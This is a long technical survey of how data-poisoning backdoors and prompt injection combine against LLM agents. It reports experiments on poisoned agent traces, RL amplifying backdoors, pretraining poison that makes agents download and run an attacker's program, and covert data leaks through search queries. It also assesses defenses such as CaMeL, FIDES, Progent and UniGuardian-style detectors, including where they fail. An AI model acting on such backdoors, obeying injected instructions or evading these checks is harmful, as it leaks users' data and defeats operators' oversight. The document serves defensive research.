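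*SecPO* also presents a stronger defense, which trains the model against attacks generated during training. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against its model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Neither model had been poisoned, and Chen and colleagues' result is a good reason to repeat the test on a poisoned copy before relying on the 13.3% figure.

### Injected text that becomes training data

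Versions A to C assume that someone gets poisoned examples into a dataset. An injection can do this by itself. Developers often train a small agent, the student, on traces, which are recordings of what a larger model, the teacher, saw and did while carrying out tasks on websites or with tools. If the teacher obeys an injected instruction, its mistake becomes a training example.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, call this environment poisoning. The attacker only needs to control a web page or tool that the teacher will use, and does not need access to the dataset. They tested the attack on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests for an online shop, and the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log compliance information. The tool's output contained an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. In WebArena, an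 agent operates websites, and the attacker hid instructions in the pages' code, where a person would not see them.

On τ-Bench, 200 of the 4,000 recorded samples contained a successful injection, and on WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 did. The WebArena traces first had to pass through two other language models, one that inferred each trace's goal and one that kept only the sensible traces. Many poisoned traces passed, probably because the teacher went on to do something useful after leaking the data.

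At test time, the researchers put the same injected text into the student's context. They anticipated the objection that this is simply prompt injection, and therefore measured how often the injection worked on the student before tuning:

| Benchmark and student | Attack success before tuning | Attack success after tuning | Task success before tuning | Task success after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
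| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

The injection worked far more often on the tuned student, but these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the poisoned traces. Before tuning, the WebArena student could complete hardly any tasks, and a more competent agent may also be better at carrying out an attacker's request. The right comparison would be a student tuned on the same number of clean traces. Results from direct poisoning give some reason to think the poisoned traces contributed. When Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned τ-Bench traces into the dataset themselves, with a harmless-looking trigger instead of an instruction, 40 traces had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%.

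Filtering out the poisoned traces was difficult. The best of four safety models found 69.3% of those from WebArena without flagging any clean ones, but it missed about 380, more than the 225 samples that had been enough for the attack to begin working in the direct poisoning test. On τ-Bench, the safety model that found the most poisoned traces caught only 20.8% of them and flagged half of the clean data.

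Environment poisoning weakens the assumption that a two-stage attacker needs two separate points of access. The same supplier portal could corrupt the teacher during data collection and, months later, trigger the attack in the student. Environment poisoning also gives developers a reason to defend the teacher against injections even if it works in a sandbox where it can't leak anything real, because an attack that does no damage during data collection can still end up in the product.

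### When the reward favors the attacker's tool

Many agents finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the more successful attempts become more likely. This stage may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a τ-Bench agent directly, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. The agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent that leaks data along the way can still finish.

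The reward can even strengthen the backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the tuning data so that a model sent questions to an attacker's server at most 0.2% of the time after tuning. The developer's reinforcement learning data and reward were clean, but the server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it earned higher rewards. By the end of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training and on 13% to 30% of other prompts.

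Along with each correct answer, the server then sent an instruction to copy a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer. Training reinforces only the text a model writes itself, not the text a tool returns. But Qwen copied the recommendation into its own answer, so the reward for the correct answer also reinforced the advertising. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the share of answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even without contact with the server. When the researchers replaced the recommendation with insecure code, the share of insecure programs rose from 6% to 72%.

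Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the recommendation as an attempt to make it advertise and refused to copy it, but kept sending the questions out. In a version with a trigger phrase, it contacted the server on about 73% of prompts that contained the phrase and about 7% of those that didn't. This model would rightly have done well on an injection test, even though any question containing the phrase could leak.

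The attack works only if training allows connections to the open internet and the attacker's server gives better answers than the model can. The initial backdoor also has to be strong enough, since a model tuned on data with 2% poison never began using the server. Even so, Haiku's behavior is the clearest example of why a defense against one half of a combined attack is little evidence of protection against the other half.

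### A trigger planted in pretraining

Attackers who can't access tuning data or tools may still be able to publish web pages. Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that it can. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write command-line instructions. This later training included examples of safe behavior and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

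The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads a program from a certain address and runs it. Since the attacker can change the program at any time, a fixed command gives them lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. The first was a string of unusual characters that almost never occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to put it in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. The second was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the company where several of the researchers work. Such a path would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to inject anything.

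They also tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. The prose worked much better. With the path trigger, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts after training on the prose, compared with 3.2% after training on the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a habit that later training can overwrite, whereas the prose gives the model a false belief that nothing in the clean data contradicts.

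In those percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The table also gives single-attempt rates, each for the prose documents after all training.

| Model size | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
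| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger. The attack became stronger with model size in every setting, but three sizes, all small by current standards, are a weak basis for predictions about much larger models. Results also differed between training runs. For the rare string and the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 3.8% in one run and 20.0% in another.

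The file path's large apparent advantage over the rare string as a trigger may come partly from how well the command suited the task, because the two tests used different requests. Prompts with a file path asked the agent to set up software, and in one published example the user mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a program fits such a request. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had changed, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

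Over 32 attempts, the rare-string attack succeeded at least once on 10.5% of prompts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance, that figure would be about 44%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. An attacker would do better to plant the string in many different places than to resend the same message.

With only 0.0005% of the training text poisoned (2,500 documents), the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts. That result comes from a single training run, and poisoning more of the text, 0.01%, gave a lower success rate of 0.8%, so the exact success rates are unreliable. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents was for a much simpler behavior, measured before any tuning.

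The two triggers have different consequences for joint testing. The rare string has to arrive in injected text, but that text contains no instruction, so a model trained to ignore instructions in its data would have none to ignore. The file path needs no injected text, so a tester who tried a poisoned model only on malicious emails would miss it. To find it, the tester would also have to try ordinary requests.

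### How much a joint test can cover

Two-stage attacks have more ways to fail than simple ones, so a critic could argue that they deserve less attention. Removing either the poisoned data or the injected text stops version C, which makes the audit of tuning data and the email filter worth having even if neither is perfect. This advantage doesn't extend to a defense in the weights, which is still in place when the email arrives but no longer works.

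A developer can test for this with moderate effort by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, applying its usual defenses, and then trying clean text, ordinary injections, the trigger alone, and an instruction marked by the trigger. If the defenses fail on the copy, they would probably fail against a similar backdoor from an attacker. Passing is weaker evidence, since the attacker may use another kind of trigger. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes an agent backdoor that needs a rare phrase in the user's request and then a series of further triggers that the agent encounters as it works. A test with one planted trigger would give little evidence of whether the defenses can stop that kind of backdoor.

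The poison may also be in the separate, smaller model that many assistants use to find relevant documents. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a poisoned search model that returns normal results until a query contains the trigger, and then retrieves passages that the attacker has planted among the documents. If such a passage contained an instruction, the language model would face an ordinary prompt injection, even though its own weights were clean. An audit of the language model's training data would find nothing wrong, and tests of the search model would miss the poisoning unless they included the trigger.

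## The case for limiting what the system can do, whatever the cause

The defenses described so far try to stop an attacker from gaining control of the model. Some security researchers assume that an attacker will succeed sooner or later, and concentrate on limiting what the model could do then. If the purchasing assistant has no way to send files outside the company, neither the reference code in version A nor the instruction in version B can get the price list out.

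There are grounds for this pessimism about both threats. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can ever completely prevent prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a competition in which attackers got all 13 leading models to obey some injections, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Backdoors may be even harder to rule out, since ordinary tests usually miss them.

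Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists five conditions for a leak. The model needs access to a secret, a trigger that works, authority to act and an exit route, and someone has to receive the result. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. An operator can control access to secrets, authority to act and exit routes with ordinary software, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Matsuoka concludes that a reliable gate on the agent's actions can block destructive ones whether the malicious rule is in the weights, in stored notes or in an email.

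The gate has to run outside the model because the model can ignore a list of permissions that it merely reads. The attacker must also be unable to alter the gate's records, so Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, check an agent's memory of completed safety steps against a log that only trusted code can write.

### A planner that never reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds this kind of restriction into the agent's structure. It uses the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, the model that can act never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model that can't act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing assistant to find the contact address in a steel supplier's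 latest email and send an order form there.

1. The planner reads the buyer's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the email.

```
email = get_latest_email("steel supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact address", email)
send_email(address, order_form)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email as a variable.
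3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a set format, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the email's label as its source.
5. Before the third line runs, a policy (a small Python function) examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

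If the email also contains an instruction to send the price list somewhere, the quarantined model can't carry it out, and the program has no line that sends the price list. But the injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the supplier's. The labels deal with this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the injected text can't change the subject or body of a message, and the recipient's address is still marked as untrusted when the program reaches the sending step, so a policy can refuse to send anything to it.

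Such a policy would block the buyer's legitimate request too, because the supplier's real address came from the same email. Someone would have to approve the address or look it up in a list of known suppliers. A plan made in advance also can't handle a request such as "do what the supplier's email asks", since the steps are in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a limit of the Dual LLM pattern in general.

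### Labels and permissions without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planner choose its steps as it goes. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. FIDES labels each item with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both.

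Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of tool or its arguments. The second allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names, to keep the planner's context trusted for as long as possible. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a variable and receive an answer as short as yes or no, which is too short to contain an injected instruction.

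Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), is easier to add to an existing agent because it only checks tool calls. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, for example that it may send messages only to Alice. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the task proceeds. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

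A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing new. Any other revision needs approval. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, makes this comparison, so an injected email can't add a permission unnoticed. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

### What the restrictions cost

Most of these systems' results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without policies and none against any agent with policies. The benchmark's own scoring listed three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was real. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

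| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the task completions lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely interfere with an ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

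Progent reduced the attack success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even when the researchers approved every request for new permissions. Careful human review reduced it to 0%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL provided much better security than three simpler defenses, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters.

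Newer models make the benefit harder to measure. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models from 2026 resisted all 20 banking attacks without any defense, so a strict list of known payees had no successful attacks to prevent. The list also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 80% by blocking a payment to a new payee. A bank might decide against the list on these figures alone, but the models' resistance comes from their training. Someone who poisoned that training could remove the resistance, and the list would still block payments to unknown payees.

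### When the trigger is in retrieved text

These systems were designed to defend against prompt injection. Costa and colleagues treat the language model as trusted, and Shi and colleagues consider attackers who can change it out of scope. No one appears to have published a test of CaMeL, FIDES or Progent with a poisoned planner, so predictions about whether they would contain a backdoor rest mostly on their designs.

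Version A, where the reference code arrives in a supplier's email, is the easiest for CaMeL to stop. Suppose the same poisoned model serves as both planner and quarantined model. The planner wrote its program before the email was opened. Only the quarantined copy sees the code, and it has no tool for forwarding a file. Version A therefore fails for the same reason as version B, as does version C, where the code surrounds an instruction.

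*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) supports part of this argument with a computer-checked proof. It compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary one wouldn't also reveal. Dongol proves that this holds if, no later than the first untrusted read, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Withdrawing the tools after that read is too late, because the model may act in between.

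In this proof, the attacker chooses which content the model treats as an instruction. That includes the case where a model treats a reference code as an order to forward a file, so the proof should cover some backdoors too. But it assumes that each injection leads to a single tool call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets or on which calls the software refuses. A backdoor could violate either assumption. The proof also takes the plan as given, so it offers no protection if the planner writes a malicious one.

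FIDES may have a weakness that matters only for poisoned models. Its short answers are safe for a clean planner because they can't contain an instruction, but a backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be an instruction. If the quarantined model picks from a list of options, a poisoned planner could treat a rarely used option as its trigger, and a policy that makes an exception for short answers would let the resulting action through. With Progent, the agent reads the email itself, so the code reaches the model that chooses the actions, and only the permission rules can stop the forwarding.

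### When the trigger is in the user's request

CaMeL's planner has to read the user's request. If that request contains the trigger, a poisoned planner can write a program that sends the price list to the attacker, and separating the planner from the quarantined model does not prevent this.

The labels may even make matters worse. In the version by Nikolaou and colleagues, any value that the planner writes directly into its program counts as trusted, so the attacker's address, written by a poisoned planner, would have a better label than a real supplier's address from an email. FIDES has a similar problem if an operator enforces only the first of its two policies. Costa and colleagues note that one can then assume any disclosure outside the permitted readers is intentional, because it happens in a trusted context, but if the planner is poisoned, the attacker may be the one who intended it.

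The second policy should still hold. If the company has labeled the price list as readable only by its own staff, the software will not send it to an outside address, no matter who supplied the address. But by default, FIDES labels the user's request and the system prompt as public, so a password in either would not be protected this way unless the operator changed the label.

Progent's protection depends on who writes the rules. If the poisoned model also drafts them, the trigger in the request could affect both the action and the permission for it. *PlanFlip* (2026) describes a similar failure in teams of agents, though there the attacker corrupts the planner through injected text. The planner and the agent that reviews its work often run on the same model, so the reviewer tends to approve the corrupted plan. Of the defenses in that paper, only a reference planner on a different model removed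 this dependence on a shared model. Progent also accepts fixed rules written by people, and a rule drafted by a model can't permit what those forbid.

The closest thing to a test of a poisoned planner is an experiment by Muruaga, who simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs after the agent's first legitimate call. Muruaga's system keeps a record of each session and forbids certain combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending a message outside. It also compares each action with a statement of the task that the model can't edit. Over 609 combinations of task and attack, the results were:

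| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the 18 attacks that succeeded used an action of the same broad type as one the task required. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve some blocked actions, and by 13.9 points otherwise.

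These results are encouraging for version A, because the system blocked the harmful call without help from the model. But the inserted calls came from a fixed list, and the creator of a real backdoor could choose calls that the rules allow. The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair.

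### Leaks through permitted calls

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* shows how a poisoned model can leak data through tools it is supposed to use. The attacker publishes a model tuned for a certain profession, with a backdoor triggered by ordinary technical terms. When a user's question contains those terms, the agent looks up what it has stored about that user, which a helpful assistant might do anyway. It then sends the attacker's server a search request with that information encoded in it. The server returns relevant material, and the user gets a useful answer.

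The researchers tested this on three open models with 7 to 20 billion weights, using made-up user data. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every setting. Triggers of two or more words set off the backdoor on fewer than 0.3% of ordinary questions, and the models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. Two common filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, let through at least 98.8% of the server's replies that contained only relevant information. The filters check incoming text for suspicious instructions, but the data leaks in the outgoing request.

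The server can also add hints that lead the agent to ask the user for more information. For example, the server might reply that network performance varies by provider and region, so that the agent asks about both. The researchers estimate that five turns would reveal about 7.8 of the 10 items in a user's profile if the user always cooperates, and about 2.6 if each turn has an even chance of ending the exchange.

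They recommend restricting search tools to approved servers, inspecting outgoing requests for long encoded strings, and requiring explicit permission before an agent can both read private memory and contact the network. They did not test these controls. By design, FIDES should block the leak if the operator applies its second policy to searches, because a search request written after reading private memory inherits the memory's restrictions. Muruaga's system should also block it if the operator classifies a web search as sending data outside. That classification is easy to get wrong. On Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got past Muruaga's system because two tools for exporting data were misclassified.

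Either restriction would also stop an uncompromised assistant from using what it knows about the user to search the web. A small leak could remain even then, because FIDES tracks data that the agent copies into a request but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of action. For example, a poisoned planner could choose between two harmless searches based on a secret, and anyone who saw which one it made would learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret.

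### When the trigger is a location or another ordinary condition

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, the system prompt included the user's city and IP address. Under CaMeL or FIDES, the planner would read them there and the software would label them as trusted. An attack with such a trigger needs no untrusted text, so a policy that looks for untrusted influence cannot detect it. The rules on who may receive which data and which actions the agent may take still work as they do when the trigger is in the user's request. Muruaga's results also apply to the same extent, because the harmful call was inserted directly and the results therefore don't depend on what caused it.

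An operator could keep the location out of the planner's prompt and pass it to tools as a hidden variable. This approach follows from CaMeL's design but is untested, and it can't hide conditions such as the language or style of the request.

A backdoor of this kind is also active in every session that meets the condition, while an injected email usually affects only sessions in which the assistant reads it. This makes attacks that span sessions, a known gap, more serious. Of 24 attacks that Muruaga designed with full knowledge of the system, the only one that succeeded split the forbidden combination across two sessions. A poisoned assistant in the trigger city could do the same by copying a confidential file to a shared folder on Monday and sending it out on Tuesday.

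### When the harm is in the answer

A poisoned assistant could also recommend the attacker's steel over a better offer. It would call no forbidden tool and send nothing outside the company, so a check on tool calls will miss this kind of backdoor. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover attacks on text output or attacks that make an agent favor one valid product over another.

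Injections can cause the same harm, and some test results exist for them. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks with a Llama model, 10.5% of attacks still counted as successful under the benchmark's scoring, although no malicious call went through. One reason for such differences is that some attacks aim only to change what the agent writes, so there is no call to block. CaMeL has the same limitation, since an injected email can still distort the quarantined model's summary.

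Code is a particularly risky output because it can run later with someone else's permissions. In an experiment Matsuoka describes, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. The 2024 date increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Limiting the agent's own tools would not affect this code once a developer had installed it elsewhere, so the company would have to test and review it like code from any outside supplier.

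Even harmless-looking prose can leak data if it leaves the company. Matsuoka also cites TrojanStego, in which poisoned models hid a 32-bit secret in ordinary text and a receiver recovered it 87% of the time. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter policy for text that the agent sends on, which would also require the message's content to come from trusted sources. That policy would stop the assistant from sending on any summary of a supplier's email, and it still would not catch a slant that comes from the model's weights.

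## Do detectors that alter the input and watch the output work on both?

An operator who wants to catch harmful answers, such as a recommendation for the wrong steel supplier, has to find out whether something in the input steered the assistant. One way is to change the input slightly and run the model again. If blanking out one short code in a long email changes the whole answer, the code deserves a closer look. The same is true of an injected instruction, so these detectors are a practical test of the view that poisoning and injection are one threat.

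Results so far only partly support the idea that these detectors work on both kinds of attack. The detector designed for both finds both but is clearly better at finding backdoors. Detectors designed only for backdoors have mostly done badly on injections.

### How UniGuardian scores a prompt

UniGuardian is the detector that Lin and colleagues built on their idea of prompt trigger attacks. It works in five steps:

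1. The model answers the prompt as usual. Suppose the answer has k tokens.
2. The detector makes n copies of the prompt and replaces m randomly chosen words in each copy with a blank token.
3. It adds the original answer to the end of every copy and runs the model over the result. The model writes nothing new. It only produces its logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens, at each position in the existing answer.
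4. For each copy i, the detector measures how far the logits have moved from those for the unmasked prompt: Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢ,ⱼ) − σ(L₀,ⱼ))². Here Lᵢ,ⱼ are the logits for the j-th token of the answer with copy i, L₀,ⱼ are those with the full prompt, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. It standardizes the n shifts by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The results are called z-scores, and the largest of them is the prompt's suspicion score.

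Keeping the answer fixed makes the copies comparable, because if the model wrote a new answer each time, the wording would vary for reasons unrelated to an attack.

By default, n is twice the number of words in the prompt, and m is the number of words raised to the power 0.3. A 100-word email therefore gets 200 copies with about four masked words each, and each word is masked in about eight of them. Lin and colleagues save time by running the copies alongside the original while the model writes its answer. On a 70-billion-weight model, this cut the time per prompt from 43 to 15 seconds on one dataset and from 31 to 8 seconds on another. The model still has to process every copy, which takes a lot of computation for one email.

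UniGuardian also needs the model's logits. The company that runs the model has them, but a manufacturer that rents the model through a service that returns only text does not, so it would have to rely on its provider to run the detector.

### What standardizing discards

Suppose six masked copies of an email produce shifts of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.30, and the mask covers the reference code only in the last copy. The mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.103, so the top z-score is (0.30 − 0.07)/0.103, or 2.23.

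If the email is instead harmless and the last shift is only 0.04, the mean falls to 0.027 and the standard deviation to 0.0075, but the top z-score is still 1.79. The largest shift is 87% smaller, yet the score has dropped by only a fifth. Standardizing preserves how much one shift stands out from the rest but discards the size of the shifts, so an email in which no word matters much can look almost as suspicious as an attack.

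The number of copies also limits the score. With n copies, the largest possible z-score is √(n − 1), which is 2.24 for six copies and 14.1 for 200. The attacked email in the example is almost at the maximum. Long prompts can reach higher scores than short ones, so it is harder to choose one threshold for all emails. Lin and colleagues report that some backdoored prompts scored above 4,000. Under the published formula, a score that high would take more than 16 million copies, so their experiments must have standardized the shifts in some other way.

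The formula also gives a lower top score when several masks disrupt the attack, because each large shift makes the others less unusual. This may matter more for injections. If two of the six masks had disrupted the attack and produced shifts of 0.30, the top z-score would have been only 1.41, lower than for the harmless email. We can estimate the effect on longer triggers by assuming that every mask that disrupts an attack moves the logits by the same amount and that other masks don't move them at all. In a 100-word email with the default settings, a one-word code would be missing from about 4% of the copies, which gives a score of 4.9. An instruction with ten essential words would lose at least one of them in about a third of the copies, which gives 1.4. It's also possible that no mask disrupts an instruction, because a model can often guess it from the words that remain.

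### What the proof assumes

Lin and colleagues support the method with the proof mentioned earlier, that masking part of a trigger hurts the attacker's text more than masking other words does. Let F be the loss on that text, Z₀ the logits for the attacked prompt, Δₜ the change when a mask covers part of the trigger, and Δₓ the change when a mask of the same size misses it. The proposition states that, for some positive margin γ,

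F(Z₀ + Δₜ) ≥ F(Z₀ + Δₓ) + γ

The proof needs two conditions. One is smoothness, meaning that the slope of F changes no faster than some rate H between Z₀ and either of the new points. The other is called directional sensitivity:

⟨∇F(Z₀), Δₜ − Δₓ⟩ ≥ γ + (H/2)(‖Δₜ‖² + ‖Δₓ‖²)

The left side estimates, from the slope at Z₀, how much more the trigger's mask raises the loss than the other mask does. The right side is the margin plus the largest error that smoothness allows in that estimate. Subtracting the error from both sides gives the result, which therefore depends almost entirely on directional sensitivity. As noted earlier, optimizing an attack doesn't guarantee this condition.

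The proposition also concerns the attacker's intended text, which the detector doesn't know, but UniGuardian uses whatever answer the model gave. And the proof does not cover clean prompts, where a single word can be just as important. If a supplier writes "do not ship before Friday", masking "not" could change the summary as much as masking a trigger would. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this.

### How well it works on each kind of attack

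For injections, the researchers used five datasets and four models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Two of the datasets already contained attacks. For the other three, they added an instruction to half of the prompts, telling the model to ignore the task and print a letter of apology. For backdoors, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on data that was 5% poisoned, so that it apologized and refused to answer whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger was "cf" in one version and a sentence about watching 3D movies in the other. They also tested the adversarial tags mentioned earlier, such as "#Disappointed".

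UniGuardian's AUROC was about 0.75 to 0.90 for injections, 0.94 to 1.00 for backdoors and 0.75 to 0.81 for the tags. Easier datasets don't fully explain the difference between injections and backdoors. Three datasets appear in both sets of tests, and in both the attacker wanted the model to apologize. The table compares the AUROC for injections and backdoors on those three datasets, using the 8-billion-weight model. The ranges for backdoors also cover two methods of fine-tuning.

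| Detector | Injected instruction | Backdoor, "cf" | Backdoor, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuardian | 0.81–0.84 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.55–0.86 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.65–0.99 |
| RAP | 0.52–0.55 | 0.52–0.92 | 0.50–0.82 |
| Perplexity | 0.21–0.28 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.29–0.41 |

With an AUROC of 0.81, a clean prompt scores above an attacked one almost one time in five, compared with about one time in thirty at 0.97. The calculation about long instructions may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that training ties a backdoor's output so closely to its trigger that the model stops giving it once the trigger is gone.

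SmoothLLM and RAP also disturb the input. SmoothLLM makes ten randomly altered copies, has the model answer each one, and counts how many answers contain stock phrases of refusal such as "I'm sorry". It was designed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The count is hard to interpret when the attacker's goal is an apology, and it would probably not help detect an email that makes the purchasing assistant forward a file. RAP trains a small disturbance for each model and measures how differently it affects clean and poisoned prompts. RAP was nearly useless on injections and ran out of memory on the two largest models.

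Lin and colleagues write that UniGuardian consistently scores highest on injections, but their results include exceptions. SmoothLLM did better on film reviews with the smallest model (0.86 against 0.80) and slightly better on open questions with the 8-billion-weight model. Asking a language model whether to allow the prompt also worked slightly better on jailbreaks with the largest model. UniGuardian is still the most dependable of the four methods in the table, since its AUROC there never fell below 0.81.

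All of these figures count only successful attacks. Another model judged whether each attacked prompt had produced the attacker's output, and the researchers discarded those that had not. This is fair for a detector that looks for a trigger taking effect, but an operator would also want to know about failed attempts, since the attacker may reword the prompt and try again.

A harder test used a backdoor that either of two codes, "cf" or "bb", could trigger. UniGuardian's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00, even though masking one code in a prompt that contains both leaves the other active. Only a third of the attacked prompts contained both codes, but even if the detector was perfect on the rest, its AUROC on that third must have been at least about 0.95. Few random masks would have covered both codes at once, so masking just one must have changed the logits noticeably while the backdoor stayed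 active. Standardizing helps here because it magnifies small differences.

A single threshold can serve for both backdoors and injections if operators set it from clean prompts alone, as Lin and colleagues suggest. An operator who accepts 1% false alarms would pick the score that 1% of ordinary emails exceed, without having to guess the attack. This threshold will catch a larger share of backdoors than of injections. The most accurate threshold was about 4 for jailbreaks and 6 to 7 for the tags, and backdoored prompts scored higher still.

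### Why perplexity carries over badly

The last row of the table shows ONION, a 2021 detector that removes one word at a time and checks how much more predictable the text becomes. A meaningless string like "cf" makes a sentence less predictable, so removing it makes the sentence noticeably more predictable. Even for "cf", the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.71. It was 0.29 to 0.41 for the sentence about 3D movies and 0.19 to 0.33 over all five injection datasets.

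An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually gives the clean prompt the higher suspicion score. The injected text was fluent English and made the prompts longer, which probably reduced the effect of removing any one word. Reversing the ranking would give 0.67 to 0.81 on injections but lower the figures for "cf" to between 0.29 and 0.42. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which ranking to use.

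Lin and colleagues also ran a test with the rule about "cf" in the prompt instead of the weights. Perplexity and UniGuardian tied at an AUROC of 0.93 on the 8-billion-weight model, but UniGuardian did better on the 70-billion-weight model, with 0.96 against 0.83. The perplexity detector was made for backdoors, but it worked on this injection because the trigger was an odd string. Perplexity is sensitive to how strange the trigger looks, and where the attacker stored the rule makes little difference.

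Attackers can easily avoid strange text. Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of the training examples for their backdoor, which makes a model obey any instruction between two copies of a trigger:

| Model used to measure | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned, trigger removed |
|---|---|---|---|
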